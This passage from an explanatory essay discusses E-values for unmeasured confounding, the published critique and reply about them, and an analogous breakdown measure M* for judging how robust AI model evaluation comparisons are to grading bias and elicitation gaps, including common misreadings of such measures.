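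VanderWeele and Ding proposed that every observational study meant as evidence of cause and effect should report an E-value or some other sensitivity analysis. They suggested calculating the E-value both for the estimate and for the end of the confidence interval closer to "no effect". The second figure accounts for sampling error and can be much smaller. For the 1987 caffeine study, the E-value is 4.0 at the estimated risk ratio of 2.3 but only 1.4 at 1.1, the lower end of the interval.

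In 2019, John Ioannidis, Yuan Jin Tan and Manuel Blum criticized the E-value in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*. One limitation is that the formula's only input is the risk ratio. Two studies with a risk ratio of 2 both get an E-value of 3.41, even if one has an obvious unrecorded cause of the illness and the other has none that anyone can think of. Researchers can also calculate an E-value and call it large without ever naming a factor that might explain the result.

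VanderWeele, Maya Mathur and Ding replied the same year in *Correcting Misinterpretations of the E-Value*. The best defense is that the E-value was never meant to settle the matter alone. *Conducting sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* explains that readers should judge whether associations of that size are plausible. That answers the charge that the measure itself is misleading, but it doesn't ensure that anyone makes the judgment. Doing so requires investigating what to compare the number with, which is much harder than adding the number to a paper.

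The same could happen with *M\**. Model A's 6.0 points are calculated from the score, the threshold and the number of questions, and would be the same whether the evaluator spent an hour or a month on the prompt. A rule that required only *M\** would therefore encourage evaluators to do only the easy part. The rule should also require the bound and its source, even if the source is only "two experts' guesses".

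### Common misreadings

*M\** is not a probability. An *M\** of 6.0 points doesn't mean the conclusion has a 6% chance of being wrong. In the example with made-up priors, the chance that the errors exceeded *M\** ranged from 1% to 34%, although *M\** was always the same.

A large *M\** also doesn't make the assumption true. With 4,000 questions, model A's *M\** is 8.7 points, but an elicitation gap of 12 points would still make the conclusion false.

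Values in different units can't be ranked by size. Model A's conclusion fails when grading bias reaches 6.0 points or, equivalently, when the grader rejects 8.5% of right answers.

Acerenza and Rosas (2026), in *Stochastic Frontier Meets Breakdown Frontier*, give a similar warning about studies of how efficiently firms turn inputs into output. They use two magnitudes, one for random noise and one for inefficiency, each the largest vertical gap between the assumed probability curve and the true one. These gaps depend on the scale of each curve and are not probabilities or percentages. A gap of 0.1 is 2.5% of the peak height if the assumed curve peaks at 4, but 50% if it peaks at 0.2. Acerenza and Rosas therefore suggest dividing each gap by the height of the peak.

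Rescaling makes the numbers easier to interpret, but it doesn't show which assumption is the greater threat. An *M\** of 4 points for grading can be safer than one of 8 points for elicitation if an audit has shown that grading bias is at most 1 point but nobody has tried a second prompt.
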